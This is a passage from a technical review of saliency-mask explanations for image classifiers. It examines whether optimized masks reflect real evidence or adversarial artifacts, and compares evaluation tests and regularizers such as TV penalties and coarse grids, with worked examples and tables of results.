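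A third explanation is that the decision boundary is crinkled. Sagemüller and Verdier illustrate this with a two-dimensional sketch of a path from a photograph to its reference image. The path detours along a thin fold of the original class's region, stays inside that region almost to the end, and then approaches the reference from a completely different direction. They prefer to speak of folds rather than isolated islands because even a path that only ever deletes more of the photograph can follow a fold. They warn that a two-dimensional sketch is a very crude representation of real image space.

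A mask that depends on a fold should be fragile, since a slightly different mask may miss the fold. It should also depend on the reference image, because a mask can reach only the folds that extend into the set of possible blends with that image. Sagemüller and Verdier's paired paths should help, since a single narrow fold is less likely to work for both paths. They tested the resulting maps with the pointing game, which checks whether a map's strongest point lies on the annotated object. On 100 COCO images, the paired paths scored 48.3%, against 30.2% for a single path with similar smoothing. The result is consistent with this explanation, but better localization is only indirect evidence about the boundary's shape.

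### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the data instead of the geometry. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted change to each image:

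E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

To test whether attacks exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets from adversarial examples. For each image, they chose a target class, used 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary network predict that class, and stored the altered image under the target label. The images look mislabeled to a person. For example, a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

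| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine kinds of animal. In the last row, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned only the visible shapes would misclassify nearly every test photograph. The new network reached 43.7% accuracy because the perturbations contained patterns that also predict the correct class in real photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations with a network trained to resist attacks, the two CIFAR-10 figures fell to 25.2% and 5.8%.

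If this account is right, a faint mask may have weakened a pattern the classifier really uses, which makes it harder to call the mask an artifact. Such a mask should also lower the score in other networks trained on similar data. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar relationship for attacks when they trained five types of network on the altered images with fixed targets. The types that learned most from these images were also the most vulnerable to attacks transferred from the original network. However, their perturbations could add any pattern, while a deletion mask can only move pixels towards the reference. Repeating the experiment with masked images would show more directly whether the explanation also holds for masks.

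A perturbation that looks meaningless may also be connected to visible features. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that some non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the larger ones that robust features detect. A mask that disturbs a small pattern may then seem unrelated to the object, even though the network learned the small and large patterns together.

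### What recent work adds

Non-robust features do not explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs. To measure how common these bugs are, the researchers attack one network and run the altered image through four copies trained from different random starting weights. If the copies' average output barely changes, the attack probably exploited a peculiarity of the first network.

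The share of adversarial attacks that transfer only weakly to copies of a network depends on the size of the attack. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues counted an attack as weakly transferable if it changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between real images of the two classes. With a limit of 3/255 on each channel, 39.6% of successful attacks were weakly transferable, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The weakly transferable attacks lay in sharply curved parts of the loss landscape, which supports the idea of an irregular boundary. A training method that discourages sharp curvature reduced their share at 3/255 to 16.2%.

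Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabeling experiment, reaching 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. When they used attacks designed not to transfer, the figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, close to guessing. Each explanation therefore applies to some adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues found many attacks of each kind with changes about as small as those of the faint mask in the linear example, so a mask's faintness does not show which weakness it exploits. However, they used small images and unrestricted perturbations.

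Other recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, reading out feature j gives

a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i·(v_j·v_i)

when the directions have length 1. Suppose an attack activates 100 unrelated features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with the target feature by 0.05. Together they add 0.5 to the target's reading, although no single one adds more than 0.005. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think this is why perturbations look like noise.

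Gorton and Lewis's main evidence comes from toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units. More superposition made these networks more vulnerable to attacks, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure of superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the best attack on small synthetic networks from the overlaps alone. PGD found nearly the same attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes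 well when the last layer had two dimensions (correlation 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this work to non-robust features. In toy data with 30 strong and 70 weak features, networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. But Elimadi had defined "non-robust" as weak when building the data, so the result is little evidence of which patterns are fragile in photographs.

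These studies used ordinary attacks, but the idea also applies to masks. Deleting scattered pixels could slightly change many unrelated features, and the overlaps between those features could then lower the class score. The mask would look meaningless to a person even though its effect followed from the network's structure.

### Masks computed on attacked images

In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi used their regularized method to compute 28×28 masks for adversarial images, which they created with one simple gradient-based attack at ε = 8. These masks looked abnormal. Fong and Vedaldi trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on 4,000 masks to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, and it classified 93.6% of another 1,000 correctly. Heatmaps from other explanation methods gave much lower accuracy.

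The masks also undid some of the attacks by blurring the regions that most supported the false label. In 40.64% of 5,000 cases, the classifier returned to the label it had predicted before the attack, and in 37.32% it gave the correct label. The two figures differ because the classifier had misclassified some of the clean images. The label predicted before the attack was always among the top five after masking. Blur by itself weakens fine perturbations, so these results would be more informative alongside those from blurring a random region of the same size. It would also help to know how often that label was already in the top five after the attack but before masking.

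Results from one simple attack may not generalize. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues note in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020) that stronger attacks have often broken published defenses. An attacker who knew about the mask detector could, for example, search for a perturbation that also produces a normal-looking mask.

Crawford and colleagues' results also suggest that the recovery rate depends on the kind of adversarial example. They applied random flips, crops, rotations and color changes to attacked CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those designed not to transfer returned to the original label. However, these transformations differ from a mask that blurs selected regions, and the attacks, with a limit of 16/255, were stronger than Fong and Vedaldi's.

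### Using an adversarial perturbation as the explanation

An unconstrained mask can turn into an adversarial attack, which suggests that attacks might serve as explanations if they are suitably constrained. Elliott and colleagues start from counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have led to a different result, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. For an image classifier, this change is an adversarial perturbation, which usually spreads far beyond the object.

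They therefore add a penalty on changes inside the network:

minimize over x′: (M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖₂² + λ‖x′ − x‖₂²

C_l(x) is the output of layer l, and the middle term is a perceptual distance that limits perturbations that grow as they pass through the network, which is how exploding gradients would help an attack. To make a saliency map, Elliott and colleagues square the change in each color channel, average the three values at every pixel and usually blur the result. The method needs no reference image, so they don't have to choose between grey, noise and blur for one.

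The perceptual term improved the maps on all the tests. The table includes results from the same comparison for Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's smooth-mask method. The deletion and insertion scores for the two perturbation methods come from maps without added blur.

| Method | Localization error (lower is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
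|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perturbation | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 81.2% |
| With perceptual term | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 85.1% |
| Smooth mask | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 88.0% |

Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalize using some of the images from these benchmarks, so their results may look slightly better than they should. The first row also gives reason to be cautious about the deletion score, because an ordinary adversarial perturbation, turned into a ranking of pixels, has a better deletion score than the smooth mask but a much worse insertion score.

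Even with the perceptual term, the perturbations were too faint for people to see. Elliott and colleagues conclude that both explanations they considered are partly right. Limiting exploding gradients concentrates the perturbation on the object, but many small changes can still combine to change the label. Such a perturbation is harder for a user to check than a mask that blurs a region, because the altered picture looks the same as the original.

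Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, constrain the visible image instead of the network's layers, using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between two images. They report that the perturbations then fall on regions that matter for the classification. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions*, apply sparse perturbations to robust classifiers. Their explanations therefore require a robust classifier, while Elliott and colleagues can explain an ordinary one.

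Jalwana and colleagues use a perturbation to explain a class instead of a single prediction. They argue, much as Dabkowski and Gal did about masks, that a perturbation optimized for one image can reflect only the peculiarities of that image. They therefore sample 256 images and search for one perturbation that makes VGG-16, a standard classifier, assign a chosen class to all of them. When the average probability of that class reaches 0.8, they pause the search, amplify the parts of the perturbation that strongly activate the network's deeper layers and remove the rest. They then resume the search and repeat this cycle several times.

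The resulting patterns contain shapes that people can associate with the chosen class, such as a nail. Jalwana and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that ordinary networks and people perceive images in fundamentally different ways. The evidence is mostly visual, and the method favors recognizable patterns because each pattern has to work on many unrelated images and the refinement step keeps only the regions that activate the deeper layers. Even if the network has learned recognizable features of a nail, a faint perturbation optimized for one photograph may not rely on them.

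## Tests that tell an artifact from evidence

A mask's appearance does not prove whether it is an artifact, even if the mask is suspiciously faint or scattered or has a recognizable shape. Researchers have therefore developed tests that use the classifier itself. The deletion score is one of the most common, but it is poorly suited to telling artifacts from evidence.

### Why a low deletion score cannot clear a mask

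The deletion score rewards the same drop in the classifier's output that the deletion game optimizes, so a good score mostly confirms that the optimizer worked. In the linear example, the artifact gets a better deletion score than the object. A ranking that starts with the 1,000 scattered background pixels makes the class lose after 2% of the image is deleted, compared with 10% for a ranking that starts with the object.

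Even a map that nobody optimized can do well on the deletion test. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues compared several methods on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A map of random numbers had a deletion score of 0.45, better than Dabkowski and Gal's masks (0.48) and Fong and Vedaldi's (0.58). A smooth blob in the center of the picture, where the object usually is, had the worst score, 0.66. Removing pixels at random scatters grey pixels across the picture, and the edges this creates may account for much of the drop in the classifier's confidence. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the deletion score provides little signal on these images. The insertion score separated the random map (0.45) from every real method (0.56 or more), but the preservation game optimizes nearly the same quantity.

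The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can outperform leading methods on existing metrics. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two masks for the same picture of a digit, one of which highlights much more than the classifier needs. Both have a deletion score of 0.118, and their insertion scores are nearly equal, at 0.981 and 0.986. A proposed replacement metric subtracts a penalty for mask size and separates them clearly, with scores of 0.617 and −0.019. But artifacts tend to be small, so a size penalty would usually favor them.

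Another approach changes how the test removes pixels. A method called ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from a whole dataset and trains a new classifier on the result, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar to it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the new classifier can then read the label from the shape of the holes. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good mask removes the object, but the hole still shows which side it was on. Rong and colleagues separate the two influences with an identity:

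I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here I is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), C is the label, M is the binary mask, and x′ is the image after removal. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third offsets the second, but it is zero when the mask can be recovered exactly from the edited image, for example when every removed pixel is filled with a color used only for removed pixels.

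Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD, therefore fills each hole by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding noise. It needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. This fill should also expose many deletion artifacts, since an isolated pixel gets back roughly its old value and any edge around it disappears. In the preservation game, however, a scattered mask can pass without marking anything in particular, because evenly spread pixels let the interpolation rebuild most of the picture. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept a random 10% of pixels and filled in the rest this way, the correct class still had an average probability of 43.9% on one network, compared with 17.4% for a solid box in the center. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists two other methods, F-Fidelity and GOAR, meant to make such tests less sensitive to the unfamiliar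 images that deletion creates.

### Transfer to other edits and other networks

If a mask marks real evidence, its effect should not depend on its exact values or on one kind of replacement. Fong and Vedaldi tested this in 2017 by blurring their finished masks further and making them binary, using thresholds from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They edited 5,000 ImageNet images with these simplified masks, using blur, noise and a constant color as replacements, and measured GoogLeNet's class probability. The probability fell quickly as the threshold rose with all three replacements, although they had not used noise or constant color to find the masks.

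The artifact in the linear example would fail this test. Gradient descent gave half of the background pixels a mask value of 0.956 and left the other half at 1. A blur wide enough to average over many pixels brings both values to about 0.978. No threshold up to 0.95 deletes any of these pixels, so the score stays at 10. The sharp version of the artifact, with 1,000 pixels fully deleted, has the same average and would also lose almost all of its effect.

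Fong and Vedaldi ran the test only on masks that they had already regularized, and they included no known artifacts or random regions of equal size. Random regions are a necessary comparison because a higher threshold deletes a larger region, and deleting a large enough region lowers the score wherever it is in the image. The results therefore support their masks, but they do not measure how reliably the test detects a bad mask. Simplifying a mask can also destroy a correct explanation. The printed characters that Li found on the COVID-19 X-rays are small, and blurring might erase a mask that traced them closely.

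Changing the replacement can also raise false alarms. Trędowicz and colleagues optimized their SEAMS masks by filling the hidden parts with blurred and distorted copies of the image. When they switched to plain grey for the evaluation, the probability of "spaniel" in one picture fell from 0.93 to 0.34, and that of "coucal", a bird, from 1.00 to 0.26. "Carousel" stayed at 0.97. The average over ten images fell from 0.93 to 0.68. They attribute the drop to the loss of the broad shapes and colors that the blur had preserved. In that case the visible pixels are real evidence, but they are sufficient only with the blurred surroundings.

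A stricter version of the test evaluates the mask on a network that wasn't used to find it. Trędowicz and colleagues did this with ViT-S/16, a transformer that processes an image in patches, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. They kept 10% of the pixels, filled in the rest with ROAD's interpolation, and averaged the class probability over 100 images.

| Pixels kept | Evaluated on ViT-S/16 | Evaluated on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
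|---|---|---|
| Mask optimized on ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Mask optimized on ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Solid box in the center | 13.5% | 17.4% |

The masks keep most of their effect on the other network, so Trędowicz and colleagues argue that the results do not come solely from fitting the masks to one model. This transfer is less impressive when compared with random pixels. The ConvNeXt-Tiny masks beat random pixels by 23.8 percentage points on their own network but by only 8.7 on the other. The ViT-S/16 masks have a small lead on both, with 7.2 points on their own network and 9.7 on the other.

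Testing a mask on a second network should catch a pattern that exploits the first network's peculiarities. It will miss a fragile pattern that many networks have learned from the same data, like those that Crawford and colleagues' stronger attacks exploited. A mask that fails to transfer is also not necessarily an artifact, because the two networks may rely on different parts of the same picture. SEAMS masks for the same class correlated at only 0.27 between the two networks, far below the agreement between repeated runs on one of them.

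Trędowicz and colleagues also replaced all of a network's weights with random values and ran the search again. The new masks correlated with the old ones at 0.28, which is evidence that SEAMS does more than trace image edges. An artifact would probably pass this check too, because it also depends on the trained weights.

### Cropping in place of masking

Dabkowski and Gal avoid the mask's fine structure altogether. They find the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, cut it out, stretch it to the classifier's input size and record the probability p of the class. The crop contains only original image content, with no partly faded pixels and no reference image. If a is the crop's share of the image area, their metric is

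s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

and lower is better. A crop that covers 20% of the image and gives a probability of 0.8 scores log(0.2) − log(0.8) = −1.39, using natural logarithms. The whole image with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11. The floor of 0.05 prevents tiny crops from dominating the results. Without it, a crop of 1% with a probability of 0.5 would score −3.91, and with it the score is −2.30.

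A widely scattered mask scores badly here because its rectangle covers almost the entire picture, so the crop may well keep the label but it isn't small. Fong and Vedaldi tested deletion in a similar way. They drew the tightest box around each thresholded map, blurred the inside, and looked for the smallest box that suppressed the class by a given amount. On average, their masks needed smaller boxes than the competing methods did at every level from 80% to 99% suppression.

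On ImageNet with GoogLeNet, Dabkowski and Gal's mask-predicting network had an average score of 0.318, close to the 0.284 for boxes people drew around the objects. A gradient map scored 0.451, a fixed box in the center 0.645, and the whole image 1.366.

However, the metric tests only the rectangle, so any mask with the same rectangle gets the same score. An artifact can therefore pass if it lies on the object. The swirls along the rim of Fong and Vedaldi's cup, for example, would probably have produced a tight box around the cup, and a classifier would have recognized the crop. Gupta and colleagues tested the smooth blob in the center, which contains no information about the network or the picture, on Imagenette. It scored −0.97 on this metric, better than all five earlier methods they tested, the best of which scored −0.85.

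Cropping can also penalize a correct mask. If the evidence is two dogs in opposite corners, the smallest rectangle around both is nearly the whole image. Stretching the crop also changes the size and proportions of everything in it, so the probability may drop because of the distortion rather than missing evidence.

### Justifying a label the model rejects

Suppose a search finds a few pixels of a bird photograph that make the classifier output "bird" when everything else is grey. This is much weaker evidence that those pixels explain the label if the same search can find other pixels that make the classifier output "frog". Gupta and colleagues build their test on this comparison and take the terms "complete" and "sound" from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can prove no false one.

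The method under test receives an image x and a label a, and returns a mask for that label. Let f(x, a) be the probability that the classifier gives the label on the full image. Let g(x, a) be the area under the insertion curve when pixels appear on a grey canvas in the order set by the mask. Completeness requires g to be high when f is high, and soundness requires g to be low when f is low:

completeness = min(g / f, 1)

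soundness = min(f / g, 1)

The best value for both scores is 1. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues set a minimum of 0.01 for g in the first formula and 0.001 for f in the second, so that negligible probabilities do not dominate. They take the worst score over all labels for each image, then average over the images.

Their worked example is an ImageNet picture that the classifier labels "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. They compare their own method, at two smoothing strengths, with a mask-predicting method by Phang and colleagues.

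| | Strong smoothing | Weak smoothing | Phang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Desk": area g | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "Desk": completeness | 0.97 | 1 | 0.64 |
| "Desk": soundness | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| "Desktop computer": area g | 0.15 | 0.29 | about 0.08 |
| "Desktop computer": completeness | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| "Desktop computer": soundness | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

Weak smoothing scores best on completeness because it justifies both labels fully, but it justifies "desktop computer" too well. Its mask reaches 0.29 for that label, to which the classifier gave only 0.13, so its soundness is 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44 (the inputs are rounded, so the last digit may differ slightly). An ordinary insertion test on the top label would have missed this.

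The linear example shows why soundness can expose selected evidence. Keeping 1,000 of the positive background pixels gives a score of +10, but the other class can be justified just as strongly by keeping 1,000 of the negative ones, which gives −10. A solid block of background cannot produce such extreme scores, because its positive and negative pixels mostly cancel. Gupta and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers whose masks must be unbroken intervals.

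Smoothing does not guarantee soundness in a real network. Gupta and colleagues show two CIFAR-10 pictures, a ship and a bird, for which the classifier gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.99. It gave "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird probabilities of at most 0.00001. They then optimized masks for these wrong labels with a TV penalty and measured the area under the insertion curve, which is the average class probability as pixels are inserted in the order set by the mask. The area was about 0.18 for "cat" and about 0.71 for "frog", compared with 0.94 and 0.90 for the correct labels. With the floor of 0.001, the soundness scores for the wrong labels are about 0.006 and 0.001.

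A method can get a good soundness score by returning the same mask for every label. A mask for "bird" gives little support to "frog", so the method appears sound although it never searched for a "frog" mask. Phang and colleagues' method does this because it computes a mask only for the top label. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do the same, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness did not fall. To detect this shortcut, they measure completeness separately for labels other than the classifier's first choice that had a probability of at least 0.01. Both single-mask methods did badly on this measure.

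A map can also score well on soundness without justifying any label. On Imagenette, the random map had a soundness of 0.69, higher than the 0.60 for Fong and Vedaldi's masks, but its completeness was only 0.38, compared with 0.57 for theirs.

Pictures with several objects cause a different difficulty. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so hiding one object can legitimately raise the probability of another. Trędowicz and colleagues show a sundae that a network labels "ice cream" with a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" with 0.44. A mask that reveals only the scoop could push "ice cream" close to 1, and its soundness would then be about 0.5 even though the scoop is the right evidence. The desk picture may be similar if there is a computer on the desk. Gupta and colleagues restrict their definitions to tasks with a single correct label and leave others to future work. Their score also describes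 a method's behavior across labels, so a low value is a reason to distrust a particular mask but does not prove it wrong.

### Small changes to the mask

A mask that preserves the label can stop doing so when more of the original picture becomes visible. Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. ResNet-50 labels a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and it gives the same label to a small set of the photograph's pixels on a blank background. Adding 20 more original pixels (10, according to the picture's caption) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Restoring the rest of the photograph changes it back to "ladybug".

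Kelly and Chockler therefore define stricter kinds of explanation. One requires the chosen pixels to preserve the label no matter which other original pixels are visible. Checking this exactly is infeasible for an ordinary image, because 50,000 remaining pixels can be visible or hidden in 2^50,000 combinations. A second kind, a complete explanation, must preserve the label when shown alone and destroy it when removed. (This is unrelated to Gupta and colleagues' completeness.) Kelly and Chockler also add a minimum confidence, because a set of pixels can keep the label even when the model's confidence is very low. For a picture of a washbasin, the model's confidence was 0.04 on the smallest sufficient set and 0.6 on the full image.

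The label a model gives after a complete explanation is removed can be informative. Without the complete explanation, the model labels the ladybug a "leaf beetle" and a colobus monkey a "guenon", another monkey. These changes make sense if the removed pixels distinguished the class from its relatives. A change to an unrelated class would be more suspicious, although it can also happen when little else of interest remains in the image. But a complete explanation can still be an artifact, because the scattered set in the linear example is both sufficient and destructive.

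Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the infeasible exact check with sampling. Their stability rate is the probability that the label survives when up to r additional features, drawn at random, become visible:

τ_r = Pr(label unchanged after adding up to r features)

To estimate this rate within ε with confidence 1 − δ, a user needs at least log(2/δ)/(2ε²) random samples. An error of 0.1 with 90% confidence requires 150 runs of the classifier, regardless of image size. The method works with any classifier and any explanation.

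Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and keep the highest-ranked quarter. In one picture, adding three patches to an explanation for "loggerhead sea turtle" changes the predicted class to "coral reef". If the added patches contain coral, they are real evidence for another class, and the original explanation may still mark the turtle correctly despite being unstable. On average, LIME, which fits simple models, and SHAP, which shares credit among patches, had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selections.

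Random additions can miss a pixel-level artifact. In the linear example, the 1,000 scattered pixels alone give a score of 10. The other 49,000 pixels sum to zero, so adding 10,000 of them at random leaves the score at 10, give or take about 0.9, and the artifact looks very stable. Adding 1,000 carefully chosen negative pixels would bring the score to zero, but it would do the same to a mask that shows exactly the object. Neither random nor chosen additions separate the two masks here. Moving each mask by one pixel would separate them, because the scattered mask would then select an almost random mixture of positive and negative pixels, while the object's mask would still cover nearly all of the object.

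In one experiment, disturbing the mask's shape exposed a known artifact. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) describes a classifier trained together with a network that chooses its masks. Each image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 4 and four solid rectangles. The masks often selected rectangles instead of the digit, the choice of rectangles encoded the label, and the classifier was about 99% accurate on the masked images. When random transparent patches also revealed other parts of the image, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Training with such patches from the start moved the masks mainly onto the digits and kept average accuracy above 93% for every digit under the same test.

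*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a mask can encode the label by revealing a single pixel, at a different position for each class, if the image has at least as many pixels as there are classes. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024), Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath study the general case of explanations whose evaluation scores are better than the visible values could justify. A fixed classifier has not learned such a code from its masks, so the 2019 result may not carry over directly to masks optimized for one image. However, that result does involve masks known to be wrong, unlike Fong and Vedaldi's transfer test.

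Trędowicz and colleagues ran PGD attacks that could change only the 5% of pixels that an explanation ranked highest. On the transformer ViT-B/16, with changes limited to 8/255, the attacks succeeded for 85.2% of images with SEAMS and 98.8% with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image. They take the lower rate as a sign that SEAMS selects more stable evidence. The difference is modest, and the measure is hard to interpret on its own, because pixels that strongly support a label are also good places to attack it. Attacks restricted to irrelevant background would also have a low success rate.

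## Total-variation penalties and low-resolution masks

Fong and Vedaldi also tried to keep the search from producing bad masks, which transfer tests, crops and soundness scores can expose afterward. They reasoned that a mask with a simple, regular shape cannot adapt to the peculiarities of a network, so they encouraged such shapes with a total-variation (TV) penalty and a mask grid much coarser than the image. Many later methods have kept one or both. In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still gives a size penalty plus a TV penalty as the standard form of the objective.

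### The regularized objective

The full version of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game is

minimize over m: λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[f_c(x_M,τ)]

The λ₁ term is the size penalty of the plain deletion game, and the λ₂ term is the TV penalty. At each grid point, the TV penalty takes the differences from the neighbors to the right and below, raises both to the power β, and adds them. The last term is the class probability, averaged over small random shifts τ between image and mask (jitter).

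The mask m has only 28×28 values for GoogLeNet. Before blending, the method enlarges it to image size:

M(v) = Σ_u g(v/s − u)·m(u)

Here v is an image pixel, s = 8 is the enlargement factor, and g is a Gaussian weight that blurs the enlarged mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The other default settings are λ₁ = 10⁻⁴, λ₂ = 10⁻² and β = 3. For their localization tests, Fong and Vedaldi raised λ₁ to 10⁻³ and lowered β to 2.

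As printed, both penalties apply to the small mask, which makes the size penalty weak. Deleting all 784 cells adds 784 × 0.0001 = 0.078 to the objective for size and nothing for TV, because neighboring cells in a uniform mask don't differ. Deleting a sharp-edged square of 4×4 cells, which covers 32×32 pixels, adds 0.0016 for size and 0.16 for the 16 steps along its boundary. Deleting the whole picture would therefore add less to the objective than deleting that square.

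With these settings, the objective favors blobs with soft edges. If the mask value changes from deleted to kept in four steps of 0.25, each step counts as 0.25³, or about 0.016, whereas a single sharp step counts as 1. The same square with three rings of partly deleted cells around it has 112 of these smaller steps and a total penalty of about 0.023, which is a seventh of the penalty for the sharp square and less than a third of the penalty for deleting everything.

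### What a TV penalty charges for

The exponent varies between methods. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, square the differences:

TV(m) = Σ (m_{i,j} − m_{i,j+1})² + Σ (m_{i,j} − m_{i+1,j})²

*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) instead sums absolute differences, to suppress isolated mask values. The exponent makes no difference for masks of zeros and ones. A deleted pixel surrounded by kept ones creates four steps of size 1, so it adds 4 to the penalty, and 1,000 isolated pixels add 4,000. A deleted 32×32-pixel block covers about the same area but adds only 4 × 32 = 128, because the steps occur only along its boundary.

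The exponent strongly affects the penalty for faint masks. The following table gives the penalty for masks at full image resolution, before multiplication by λ₂. The last two rows come from the linear example, where the object covers 5,000 pixels and gradient descent dims 22,500 background pixels by 4.4%.

| Mask | Absolute differences | Squared | Cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 isolated pixels, fully deleted | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
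| One 32×32 block, fully deleted | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| The same block in a corner of the image | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 10,000 isolated pixels, dimmed by 0.1 | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Faint artifact of the linear example | about 2,000 | about 89 | about 4 |
| Object of the linear example, as a 71×71 square | 284 | 284 | 284 |

The 10,000 dimmed pixels lose as much in total as 1,000 deleted ones. Their penalty is also the same with absolute differences, but with β = 3 it is only 1% of the penalty for the deleted pixels. With absolute differences, the penalty on the faint artifact is seven times that on the object the mask should have marked. With cubed differences, the artifact has the lower penalty, although softening the object's edges over ten pixels would reduce the object's penalty to about 3 and make the two nearly equal.

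A TV penalty with a high exponent therefore works well against sharp, isolated marks and poorly against faint, widespread patterns. A larger λ₂ can make up for this, but it also penalizes the boundaries of real objects more heavily. Fong and Vedaldi combined the penalty with a coarse grid, which already ruled out patterns finer than 8 pixels.

Phang and colleagues trained mask-predicting networks with TV weights between 0 and 0.05 and kept the weight that gave the lowest localization error. For a fixed classifier and a single objective, the best weight was 0.01 or 0.05. When they combined an objective for the visible part of the image with one for the hidden part, it fell to 0.001. In one setup that kept training the classifier on masked images, the best weight was zero. They searched randomly and judged masks by their agreement with object boxes, so the exact values mean little, but the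 pattern suggests that other constraints can partly replace the TV penalty.

### What a coarse grid averages away

On a coarse grid, positive and negative contributions partly cancel within each cell. In the linear example, each object pixel contributes +0.002, and each background pixel contributes +0.01 or −0.01. In a cell k pixels wide, the object's contributions add up to 0.002·k², while the background's typically add up to about 0.01·k, either positive or negative. The ratio of the object's total to the background's is therefore 0.2·k, which grows with cell width and exceeds 1 when cells are more than 5 pixels wide.

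| Cell size in pixels | Object cell | Typical background cell | Background cells that beat an object cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 22,500 of 45,000 |
| 8×8 | 0.128 | 0.08 | about 36 of 703 |
| 16×16 | 0.512 | 0.16 | about 0.1 of 176 |

With 8×8 cells, the size Fong and Vedaldi use, by chance, deleting any one of 36 background cells still lowers the score more than deleting an object cell. The smallest mask that brings the score to zero would delete those 36 cells first, lowering the score by about 5.9, and then about 32 of the object's 78 cells. More than half of the mask's effect would come from the background. With 16×16 cells, the smallest such mask is almost always the object.

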